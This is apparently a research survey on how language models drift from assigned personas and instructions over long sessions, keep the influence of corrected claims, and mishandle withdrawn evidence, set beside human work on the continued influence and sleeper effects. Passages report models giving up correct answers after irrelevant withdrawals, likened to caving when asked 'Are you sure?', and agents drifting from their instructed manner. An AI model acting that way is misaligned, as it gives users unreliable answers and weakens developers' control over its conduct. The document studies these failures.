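The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's ratings gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but averages from five judge models ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, with a consensus of 0.037. The judges were more consistent in ranking models by drift, and all of them put Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Newer models still vary widely. In September 2026, the main judge's ratings gave gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

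### Early onset and the effect of compaction

Drift usually appeared early and then stopped growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after the first step of the session, where a step is one message from the user or the agent. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but a gap of 0.68 by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was slightly larger in the first third than in the last.

The main measurements used a fixed-length window of the session, so later snapshots didn't necessarily contain more text and gradual dilution could have gone unnoticed. With full transcripts, the gap still changed by only 0.01 from start to end, but the margin of error was nearly 0.2 either way.

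Compaction removes old messages, but it did not measurably reset the model's manner. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. But in the long session given to all 23 models, the second snapshot came 100 steps after each compaction. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 took no more than 25 steps to drift from a fresh start, so compaction could have reset them briefly without the test detecting it.

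### Why shuffled and unrelated sessions had the same effect

Ding and colleagues also tried a shuffled version of the real session and a session from unrelated work. In both cases, the drift differed from the original by less than 0.02 points on average. This rules out explanations that depend on the order of events, which shuffling destroyed, or on a growing relationship with a particular user, since the unrelated session had a different history.

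The most likely explanation is that any real coding session contains many examples of the same direct manner, with firm recommendations and replies that go straight to the task. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, examples count equally in any order, so shuffling them should make no difference. Shuffling would also make no difference if the model favored recent text, because a shuffled coding session still ends with coding talk. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by putting cautious replies at one end of a transcript and direct replies at the other, then swapping them.

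Length probably matters as well. In another comparison, ratings after real sessions were 0.20 points lower than after meaningless text and 0.68 points lower than with no earlier text, so meaningless text alone lowered the rating by about 0.48 points, or 70% of the total drop. This looks like dilution, although pages of nonsense might change a model's manner for other reasons. The drift gap is designed to exclude this effect and measure only what the content adds.

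### Reminders

The obvious remedy for a weakened influence is to repeat it. Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the test question. In it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, then demonstrated a bare one-line answer. Ratings rose close to the maximum in nearly every model. They stayed there through 20 more turns in Sonnet 4.5 and about 100 messages in Sonnet 5, but the effect of restating the session's goal faded.

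Further tests on Sonnet 5 separated the effect of the reminder's content from that of its form. The average rating was 1.54 with no insertion, between 1.90 and 2.16 with unrelated exchanges of the same form, and 2.91 with the reminder. Any fresh exchange therefore helped a little, but most of the gain came from the reminder's content. Stating the instruction twice, once before the session and once before the question, worked just as well, at 2.99.

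The experiment shows that a new instruction near the end of the context can override the session, but saying that the reminder restores the original manner would overstate the result. The reminder includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the test questions are about its preferences, so the reminder comes close to supplying the high-scoring answer. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 2.77 with the reminder, far above its starting point.

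Position may be part of the reason. The identity statement raised the ratings of four Anthropic models by 0.15 to 0.43 points more when it was a reminder in a recent user message than when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. But the two versions also differed in who appeared to be speaking, and the recent one came with the demonstration.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared reminders in 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent, while a two-sentence request to remember the description reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. An instruction about the specific behaviours that had become too weak or too strong reduced drift by 87 percent. Sending reminders once drift appeared worked no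 better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

The specific instruction had an unfair advantage because the model that wrote it was given ratings from the same questionnaire that measured the outcome. Each reminder also stayed in the context for only one reply, so any longer effect had to come through that reply, which remained in the transcript as a new example of the character.

### Instructions to do something later

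An instruction can lose its effect even within a single answer. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added other tasks to writing requests that included a formatting rule. Adding five arithmetic problems reduced how often Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule from 88.9 to 70.4 percent. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end the answer. Adding one arithmetic problem cut DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with those rules by 50 percentage points, though that figure comes from only six prompts. Its compliance with bans on certain words didn't fall.

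Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. Mittal points out that a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase matters only once, hundreds of tokens after the instruction. Competition could add to this difference, since each sentence that obeys a ban adds an example of obedience, while a required ending has no examples until it is due.

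Putting the rule under a prominent label and adding a reminder at the end raised compliance to 90–100 percent. However, the new prompts also left out the original writing request, so the models had one fewer task. That may be why compliance was often higher than before any tasks were added.

### When the instruction is missing

Apparent drift can also come from a fault in the program around the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of OpenClaw. After a series of automated heartbeat checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. The program had been sending the persona when a session started but not when it resumed. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated checks weakened the persona, but 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt throughout, including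 an exact replay of the incident, produced no failures.

When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third party, compared with 0 of 20 when the program reloaded the persona every time. One heartbeat check was enough to cause the failures, and fifteen caused no more. When a conversation with many references to the persona replaced the heartbeat, none of 20 sessions lost the persona on the next turn, even though the system prompt no longer mentioned Paul. Examples in the transcript could therefore maintain the persona for at least one turn without the instruction. Putting the instruction back restored the persona in all 10 sessions tested.

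A normal-sounding conversation was poor evidence that an agent had recovered. Eighteen agents appeared to recover after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking, only one answered as Paul. All 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt answered as Paul.

### The trained default or the session

The model's ordinary manner replaced the HAL persona, and Claude replaced the Paul persona. Both changes look like an influence fading towards the trained default, but the rest of the context also encouraged that default. HAL's dialogues were full of ordinary tasks, and Paul's sessions still had a long system prompt for the underlying coding program.

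The coding sessions are more informative because the trained default itself weakened there. A default can't fade towards itself, so the content of the session must have caused at least the part of the change that filler didn't produce. The behaviour of Li and colleagues' model was also displaced, rather than just fading, when the model took up the other speaker's instruction.

Conversations between models suggest that a model's default style and the current conversation both affect how it replies. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a style that was recognisably its own across topics. The same happened in discussions without assigned sides. When different models debated, they drew each other towards their own styles, but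 unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

The models' styles were similar at the start of these conversations and diverged over later turns. A model's default after twenty turns can therefore differ from its default in a fresh chat, which makes the phrase "returning to the default" imprecise.

The log-odds account allows for either outcome. If the session contains nothing relevant, or its examples cancel out, the model follows its trained inclination. Many examples of another manner can outweigh that inclination. A direct test would assign a model one unusual manner, fill the session with replies in a second, and check whether the model ends up with the second manner or its ordinary one. The account also predicts that unrelated exchanges will only slightly weaken a stance the model was persuaded to take, since they contain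 no evidence on the question, and that a few replies that assume the model's earlier view will weaken it much more.

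## What remains after a claim is corrected or withdrawn

People often keep relying on a claim after reading a correction, even if they remember the correction well. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Since the effect doesn't depend on forgetting, it could also occur in a language model that still has both the claim and the correction in its context.

### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had students read messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that a closet had contained flammable materials, and later that it had been empty. A control group read only that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the first group mentioned the flammable materials far more often when explaining the fire. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023)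 put the difference at about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large, and replicated the effect in 44 French speakers.

People may keep relying on a corrected claim because they drew conclusions from it before the correction and didn't revise them all. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested this with 64 students. Some read the correction in the message right after the claim, when they had drawn few conclusions from it, and others read it near the end of the series. Both groups relied on the false claim about equally often, so at least part of its influence must arise when people reason after the correction.

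*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes two leading explanations for why people keep relying on a corrected claim, which can both be true. In the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. In the model-updating account, readers build a mental picture of an event, such as a fire, and don't fully revise it, partly because removing the claim would leave the event without a cause. This fits the usual finding that corrections work better when they supply another cause. However, in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) reran one of the fire experiments online with 78 people and found that a correction that blamed arson had no clear advantage over one that gave no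 other cause.

Hey and colleagues tested the accounts with 435 people, who read that a company had poisoned a town's water and then that it had not. The claim and the correction each came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger. Each statement had more influence when it came from the journalist, but only if readers learned the source before reading the statement. Learning it afterwards had no effect, even though readers could still have used it in their judgements. This supports the model-updating account, though some of the results didn't fit it.

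The effect doesn't always appear. In *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), people read a damaging statement about a person and then a retraction. The paper found mixed evidence that the statement still influenced their impressions of him.

Merely mentioning a false claim may also produce what looks like continued influence. Laurent and colleagues discuss two later experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group never read the original claim but did read a correction that named the paint and gas cylinders. This group referred to the paint and cylinders as often as the group that had read the claim. The correction may have given people the idea, or it may have worked and left both groups at the same level.

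### Mere mention in a model

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to tokens that have already appeared in the context, even random ones. They call this contextual entrainment. False statements raised the probability more than true ones did, so meaning also matters. Switching off a particular set of attention heads greatly reduced the effect.

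A correction that names the old value can make a model more likely to output that value just by repeating it. To measure how much a corrected claim still influences the model, an experimenter has to compare it with another text that mentions the same value equally often.

### A corrected meeting day

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, made this comparison in nine open models. (The study is separate from the work on coding sessions by Ding, Yu and colleagues.) It used 200 short items about things such as a person's profession or the day of a meeting. In one, the context puts a meeting on Thursday and then corrects the day to Monday, and the model has to complete the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". Ding measured the log-odds of the old value against the new one,

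M = ln P(Thursday) − ln P(Monday).

In the control, the first sentence puts a dinner on Thursday instead of the meeting. The word "Thursday" appears just as often, but never as the day of the meeting. The pull of the corrected claim is the difference

R = M(corrected claim) − M(control).

In eight of the nine models, the pull towards the old value was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats. A pull of R nats multiplies the odds by e^R, so the old value's odds against the new one were about 1.8 to 10 times what they would have been from mere mention.

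The table also shows how much of the pull remained when Ding blocked parts of the model's attention.

| Model | Pull (nats) | Odds multiplied by | Pull left when the answer can't attend to the old statement | Pull left when later positions can't attend to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B Base | 2.26 | 9.6 | 208% | −3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.17 | 8.8 | 134% | −6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.88 | 6.6 | 48% | −20% |
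| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.79 | 6.0 | 164% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.65 | 5.2 | 110% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.57 | 4.8 | 112% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 3.9 | 16% | 113% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 1.8 | −302% | 290% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | −2.23 | 0.1 | – | – |

A model can be pulled towards the old value and still give a different answer. Suppose the odds of Thursday against Monday are 1 to 50 in the control, which gives Thursday a probability of about 2 percent if those are the only options. With Llama 3.1 70B's pull, the odds become 6.6 to 50, or about 12 percent, so Monday is still much more likely. R measures only how much the earlier claim raises the old value's chances, although Ding writes that eight of the nine models "still prefer" that value after its correction.

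Seven of the nine were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Of the two that had this training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a strong pull towards the old value, while Qwen2.5-7B Instruct moved away from it by about as much. The base version of that Qwen model had a pull of 1.35 nats towards the old value, so assistant training may change how a model responds to corrections. Two models are too few to tell what is typical of assistants. Ding tested each model straight after the correction, so the results don't show whether the pull would fade over distractor turns.

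### How the old value reaches the answer

The models Ding tested compute an internal state for each token as they read it, and later text can't change that state. The states for "The meeting is on Thursday" are the same whether or not a correction follows. The model-updating account describes people who don't fully revise an earlier picture, but these models can't revise their earlier states at all. They can only add new ones, and the answer depends on which states the model uses.

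Ding blocked attention between chosen parts of the text to find out how the old value still influences the answer after a correction. In five models, the old value's influence grew when the answer could not attend to the original statement, so the value was not coming directly from that statement. Little or none of the influence remained when the later positions could not attend to the statement. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through the text after the statement, including the correction. This is likely because the model attends to the original statement while it processes the correction, so the correction's internal states contain information about both the old day and the new one.

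Qwen2.5-7B seems to read the original statement directly even after it is corrected or withdrawn, because blocking the model's direct access to it removed most of the statement's remaining influence. The same block removed about half of that influence in Llama 3.1 70B. The percentages for Qwen2.5-32B are extreme because they were calculated by dividing by a very small influence, so we can't conclude much from them.

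The direct route is clearer in Ding's main experiment, which used grammatically misleading sentences. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then have to give up that reading at "ran". After such a sentence, models were more inclined to read a noun in a new, similar sentence as the object of its verb. The effect was about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which the noun really was the object. Ding then replaced the models' internal states for "the deer" with states from a version with a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. This removed about 63 percent of the effect on average across nine models, and nearly all of it in the two largest.

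Both routes suggest that adding a correction works less well than deleting the false statement. If a program deletes the statement and the model reprocesses the remaining text, the statement's states are gone, and later states can't contain the claim unless the later text repeats it.

A warning before the claim might also help, since the model would then process the claim with the warning already in context. Ding tested a version that opened with the label "Mistake" instead of "Note". Compared with a correction alone, this lowered the old value's log-odds by about 2 nats in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 0.1 to 0.6 nats in five other models. It made no difference in Gemma 2 9B and raised the log-odds in two Qwen models. These results are less consistent than those of Hey and colleagues, whose readers used a source's reputation only if they knew it in advance.

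### When the evidence goes but the answer should stay

Sometimes a correction removes the evidence for a conclusion without making the conclusion wrong. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether models can tell a conclusion that has lost support from one that is wrong. The right answer depends on the evidence that remains after the withdrawal. The model should stop relying on the withdrawn statement, but it shouldn't treat the withdrawal as a claim that the opposite is true.

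In the simplest task, the model chooses among three candidates. It must pick the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In the matching case, A and B swap scores, so the correct answer changes from B to A after the withdrawal.

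Both cases are necessary because a model could get the second one right without considering the scores properly. If it always rejected B after the withdrawal and chose the best of the others, it would be right whenever the answer should change, but it would also reject B when B is still the right answer.

Many of the ten open models behaved similarly. They answered almost every question correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they averaged 93.1 percent accuracy when the answer should change but only 46.7 percent when it should stay the same. The models differed widely in the second case, with OLMo-3-7B keeping the right answer 0.2 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B 97.8 percent.

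Park and colleagues also used three harder tasks. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and identifies where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it judges whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with and without a short written reason before the final answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, no reason | Should stay, with reason | Should change, no reason | Should change, with reason |
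|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and scores | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Writing a reason helped models keep correct answers on every task. On the simple task, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 17.1 to 97.5 percent. But the improvement doesn't always show better judgement. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 61.7 to 97.5 percent when it should have kept its answer and fell from 55.8 to 43.2 percent when it should have changed it, so writing a reason seems to have made it more likely to keep its answer in either case.

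The written reasons also show how some of the errors happened. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two larger Gemma models stated the rule correctly but then chose X, describing its score of 774 as the highest. They had treated S as removed from the contest when it had only lost its priority.

Instructions helped much less. In five of the models, an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the simple task by 8.6 percentage points when the correct answer stayed the same. A general instruction to answer carefully raised it by 7.0 points, so little of the gain came from mentioning the evidence. Across all four tasks, the average gains were 3.2 and 1.4 points, respectively. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports a similar limit in people, who relied less on a retracted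 claim after a detailed warning about the continued influence effect but still relied on it somewhat.

Training helped far more on the task it covered than on other tasks. Park and colleagues trained the same five models on correct answers to the simple task, which raised accuracy by an average of 44.5 points when the answer should stay the same. It added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks. The models may mainly have learned how to handle priorities and scores, rather than how to reconsider evidence in general.

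### Keeping the claim and dropping the conclusion

Ding's models responded too little to a correction, while many of Park and colleagues' models responded too much. The results are compatible because Ding measured whether a corrected value still affected the prediction of that same value, while Park and colleagues measured whether a conclusion survived when one of the reasons for it was gone. A withdrawal could make a model stop choosing B and still leave it slightly more likely to say, if asked, that B has priority.

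Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It had a pull of 1.79 nats towards values that had since been corrected, yet on the simple task it kept the right answer 91.1 percent of the time and changed its answer when it should have 96.8 percent of the time. A model can therefore retain a sizeable trace of an old claim and still usually make the right choice. But the same model kept the right answer only 16.4 percent of the time on FOLIO, so its success on the simple task doesn't show a general ability to weigh what remains after a claim is corrected or withdrawn.

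The FOLIO results suggest that some models treat any withdrawal as a sign that their answer is wrong, whatever the withdrawn statement was about. In Park and colleagues' example, the premises are that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna doesn't affect the conclusion that Milo is an animal. Yet in cases like this, where the answer should stay the same, accuracy fell to about half its level before the withdrawal. The models did well when the withdrawal removed the support for their answer, but the right answer in those cases was always "Unknown", which a model could give in response to any withdrawal.

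This looks more like a reaction to a peripheral cue than a reassessment of the evidence, and it resembles the way models abandon correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" A control that repeated the question after an irrelevant remark would show how much of the drop the withdrawal itself caused. Models can also fail to change an answer when they should. On bAbI, models that gave no reason did worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same.

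The two studies suggest different risks for a persuaded model. If two independent arguments support its new stance and the persuader retracts one, the model may drop the stance even though the other argument still holds. If the persuader retracts the only argument, the model may change its answer back but still lean slightly towards the persuader's claim. Researchers could test for both risks by asking for the stance and measuring the answer probabilities before and after each retraction. They would also need control trials in which the persuader retracts something irrelevant.

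### Memories that are only partly corrected

An agent that relies on notes can see a correction and still fail to correct the notes. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, studied agents whose memory is a short text that a model rewrites after every step. Each new version depends on the current subtask, the previous version, the agent's last action and what the agent now observes:

new memory = f(subtask, previous memory, last action, new observation).

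The part of the agent that chooses actions sees this memory and the latest observation, but not the full history. An old claim therefore persists only if each rewrite of the memory copies it, whereas in Ding's experiment it persisted because its original text was still in the context. Copying also makes an old claim look current, because the new text doesn't show when the agent first recorded it.

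In one run of an agent based on Llama 3.2 3B, the agent's memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The updated memory had the correct room but still listed the substance in the pot.

Over the following steps, the false claim about the pot stayed in the memory through several more observations of an empty pot, then became ambiguous and finally disappeared without being corrected. The location was right for a while and then became wrong again, although the agent hadn't left the kitchen. Checking only the final memory would have missed how long the pot error lasted, and checking only just after the first update would have missed the return of the location error.

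Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing the results, so it shows that uneven correction can happen but not how often. They also tested several training methods meant to improve agents' memories. One was meant to keep small changes in one version of the memory from causing large changes in the next, and it raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 48.6. The researchers didn't measure whether these agents carried fewer errors forward. An agent that forgot more would also repeat fewer false claims, but it would lose true ones that it needed later.

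Chao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called STALE for the related problem of outdated memories. Park and colleagues describe it as a test of whether agents recognise memories that later observations have made invalid, and whether they act accordingly. An agent can do the first without the second, like the models that identified the more reliable source almost every time but ignored its record when choosing between claims. For example, an agent might say, when asked, that a customer's saved address is out of date and still send the next parcel there. An agent that never saw the change of address has no reason to doubt the saved one.

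## The sleeper effect in people

A discounting cue gives people a reason to distrust a message. It may be the name of an unreliable source or an editor's note that the conclusion is false. In the sleeper effect, this distrust fades before the message's influence does, so the message persuades people more after several weeks than it did at first. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether the effect existed.

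### Army films and *Pravda*

The pattern appeared in data as early as the 1930s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, but systematic research grew out of the Second World War. The psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues studied how the army's *Why We Fight* propaganda films affected US soldiers. The films taught the men many facts but had limited effects on their opinions and little or none on their motivation, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). For one film, about the Battle of Britain according to PsyBlog's *Sleeper Effect In Psychology*, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield surveyed some soldiers after five days and others after nine weeks. The gap in opinion between men who had seen the film and men who hadn't was wider after nine weeks.

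In their 1949 book, they suggested that soldiers at first discounted the film because they suspected its makers' motives, and later remembered its claims but not who had made it. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no group that saw the same film from a trusted source.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, compared the effects of trusted and distrusted sources. Yale history students read four short articles, each with the name of its supposed source at the end. Some read an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent considered trustworthy. Students learned about as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, but trusted sources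 changed more opinions. The share of cases in which opinions moved towards the article, minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0 percent with a trusted source and 6.6 percent with a distrusted one.

Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost some of their influence, while the distrusted ones had kept theirs or gained slightly. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculated these gains as 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations across the four topics, and none was clearly different from zero. Only 61 students had attended all three sessions.

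### Absolute and relative effects

Hovland and Weiss's result could come from a rise in the distrusted group, a fall in the trusted group, or both. Psychologists now call it an absolute sleeper effect when influence rises over time in the group that received the discounting cue. In a relative sleeper effect, influence falls in that group, but less than in a group without the cue. The table gives invented average agreement scores, from 0 to 100, for just after the message and some weeks later.

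| Pattern | No message | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute effect | 40 → 40 | 60 → 48 | 42 → 50 |
| Relative effect | 40 → 40 | 60 → 48 | 42 → 41 |
| Rise shared with the control group | 40 → 48 | 60 → 56 | 42 → 50 |
| Fading boomerang | 40 → 40 | 60 → 48 | 32 → 40 |

In the first row, people who received the distrusted message are 2 points above the control group at first and 10 points above it later, an increase that ordinary fading can't produce.

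It can easily produce the second row. Suppose both groups lose 60 percent of their initial gain. The trusted group gained 20 points and loses 12, while the distrusted group gained 2 and loses about 1. The gap between the groups shrinks from 18 points to about 7, and a statistical test may well find that they changed by different amounts, even though nobody became more persuaded or had to lose their doubts.

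The last two rows show why interpreting even a rise requires a control group. In the third row, something other than the message, such as the news, has moved everyone by 8 points. Kumkale and Albarracín also class this as a relative sleeper effect. In the fourth row, the message first pushed people away from its conclusion, and they have drifted back to where they would have been without it.

### The attempt to bury it

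Gillig and Greenwald wanted to use the sleeper effect to study something else but couldn't produce it, as they report in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (1974). They ran the experiment seven times and got usable data from 656 of 717 participants. Participants watched a videotaped argument against penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or in favour of large doses of vitamin C. In the first two runs, the distrusted speaker was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. In later runs, the experimenters instead warned participants that the content might not be factual. Participants gave their opinions soon after the message and again 10 to 14 days later.

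The crucial comparison used only the 273 participants who heard from a distrusted source and gave their opinions both times. Their average opinion hardly changed. The sample was still large by the standards of this research, and with a standard error of 0.14 on a 15-point scale, the experiments had a 95 percent chance of detecting a rise of half a point. In the vitamin C run, the message had at first pushed people away from its position, which made a later rise more likely. Without that run, agreement fell slightly.

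The relative pattern did appear in the three runs that included a trusted source. Agreement with that source fell significantly when participants hadn't received counterarguments beforehand, while agreement with the distrusted source stayed level. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that this decline could explain the earlier laboratory findings, none of which included a statistically significant rise in the distrusted group. The 1949 study had reported a rise, but only on some of its opinion questions, and it gave no rule for predicting which. About three quarters of the recent textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves nevertheless presented the effect as established.

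Their experiments were all on health topics. Participants learned about the source before they heard the message, and this order turned out to matter a great deal.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Hovland originally explained the effect as forgetting, in which people forget the source but remember the message. Hovland and Weiss dropped this explanation because most of their students could still name the sources four weeks later. They proposed dissociation instead, in which people remember both the source and the message but no longer connect them. A student might remember reading about atomic submarines and reading something from *Pravda*, without connecting the two when asked about submarines.

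Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, proposed a third explanation, differential decay. They treat the message and the cue as two opposing influences that people never properly combine, and the cue's influence fades faster. A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that the message is worth 24 points and loses half its influence every six weeks, while the cue is worth −24 points and loses half every two weeks. After t weeks,

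net influence = 24 × 2^(−t/6) − 24 × 2^(−t/2).

| Weeks | Message | Cue | Net influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | −24 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −12 | 7 |
| 6 | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | −0.4 | 5.6 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Neither influence ever grows, but their sum rises for nearly five weeks before it falls. An experimenter who waited 24 weeks would miss most of the effect. If both influences faded at the same rate, the sum would stay at zero.

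The explanations differ on whether it matters when people meet the cue.

| Explanation | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Influence rises once people forget the source | The same |
| Dissociation | Influence rises as the link weakens | The same |
| Differential decay | Little or no rise | Influence rises |

On the third account, people who already distrust the source argue with the message as they read it. The message then has less influence to recover later, and people are more likely to store it together with its source. Hey and colleagues likewise note that low credibility may work as a forewarning. A cue that comes after the message can't affect how people read it. Pratkanis and colleagues also draw on an older finding that when people receive two opposing messages in quick succession, the second has more influence right afterwards, but the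 first has more influence later.

The contrast isn't completely firm. Supporters of dissociation could add that a cue placed last forms a weaker link with the message, which would make their prediction match the third. The forgetting explanation could be adjusted just as easily by assuming that people forget a late cue sooner than an early one.

### Moving the cue to the end

Pratkanis and colleagues tested the order of the cue and the message in 17 experiments. In the first 16, a total of 478 people read short messages on a computer about consumer products or public policy, and the delay was set by how many other screens they saw before the opinion question. Influence rose significantly in five of 26 tests, and in four of those five the cue came after the message. The average effect was 0.065 with the cue last and −0.016 with the cue before or alongside the message; an effect of 0.2 is conventionally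 considered small. The seventh experiment showed a clear rise, but the rise disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly.

The seventeenth experiment gave a stronger result. It followed a 1978 study in which Charles Gruder and colleagues found the absolute sleeper effect. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. In a note after the article, an editor reported that new research had proved the conclusion false. Students then rated how trustworthy the author was and gave their own opinions. Six weeks later, an interviewer telephoned them for a supposedly unrelated survey and reached 294 of the 400.

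Students who read the note last began close to the control group and had moved significantly towards the article's position six weeks later. Those who read the note first were moderately persuaded at the start, and their agreement then fell slightly.

In this experiment, students who had read the article without the editor's note lost so much of their initial agreement that, by Gruder and colleagues' own criteria, too little of the article's influence remained for a sleeper effect. Pratkanis and colleagues attribute this to imprecise measurement, which is plausible with about 55 to 60 people per group, but the rise in agreement was measured just as imprecisely.

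### The evidence combined

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The table gives the average change in agreement between the first and the later measurement, in standard deviations.

| Group | Average change | 95% interval | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a trusted source or similar cue | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 | 47 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 | 17 |
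| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | +0.03 to +0.13 | 72 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to +0.20 | 13 |

On average, the sleeper effect was only relative. The third row shows a small increase in persuasion, but people who received no message changed by the same amount.

The rise was larger when the cue followed the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message, the conditions for elaboration. With the cue last, the average rise was 0.24 when people read the message more than once, 0.26 when the topic affected them and 0.25 when they already knew a lot about it. All three are significantly larger than the change in the no-message groups, so they count as absolute effects. The averages were between 0.05 and 0.11 when the cue came last but these conditions were missing, and close to zero whenever the cue came first.

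The theory also requires a persuasive message and a cue strong enough to cancel its effect. Kumkale and Albarracín used the initial change in attitude to check this. The messages persuaded people who read them without a cue, so an initial change near zero suggests that the cue had suppressed a real influence. The later rise in persuasion was about 0.05 larger for every 0.1 less initial change. Part of that relationship comes from how the later change is calculated, as they partly acknowledge. Researchers subtract the first measurement from the later one, so a chance error that lowers the first measurement makes the later change look larger.

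The favourable results also come from a narrow set of materials. Of the ten data sets in which the cue came last and the topic affected the participants, eight were about the four-day working week. A ninth, on a ban on left turns at red lights, showed no change.

The change in influence also depended on the type of cue. Influence rose by 0.22 on average after explicit disclaimers, which always came after the message, but by only 0.02 when the cue was a distrusted source. Even when the distrusted source was named after the message, the average rise was 0.09, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.21. The evidence for the sleeper effect is therefore strongest for people who read a convincing article and then learn that its conclusion is false. It is much weaker for the textbook version, in which people are gradually persuaded by a speaker they distrust.

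Longer delays did not produce larger effects. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that over a longer delay people forget the arguments as well as the source. Under differential decay, the effect could also have peaked before a long delay ended.

### When the source outlasts the argument

All of these experiments assumed that the arguments were good and that people doubted the source. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) examined the reverse case, in which a credible source presents weak arguments. If the weak arguments limit the source's influence at first, that influence might rise later as people forget the arguments. Albarracín gives an example in a University of Illinois press release of a trusted brand with a weak product. Customers who try the product aren't impressed, but later they forget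 the details and think better of it.

In the first two experiments, students evaluated campaign advertisements for an invented student party. Weak arguments included a plan to put cameras in the registrar's office so students could check the queue from home. The credible candidates were experienced students of law and political science, and the others were part-time students who hadn't chosen a subject. The experimenters directed each student's attention to either the arguments or the candidates, and measured support for the party twice, about 45 minutes apart, on a scale from −5 to 5.

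| Advertisements | Attention on | Change, 215 students | Change, 74 students |
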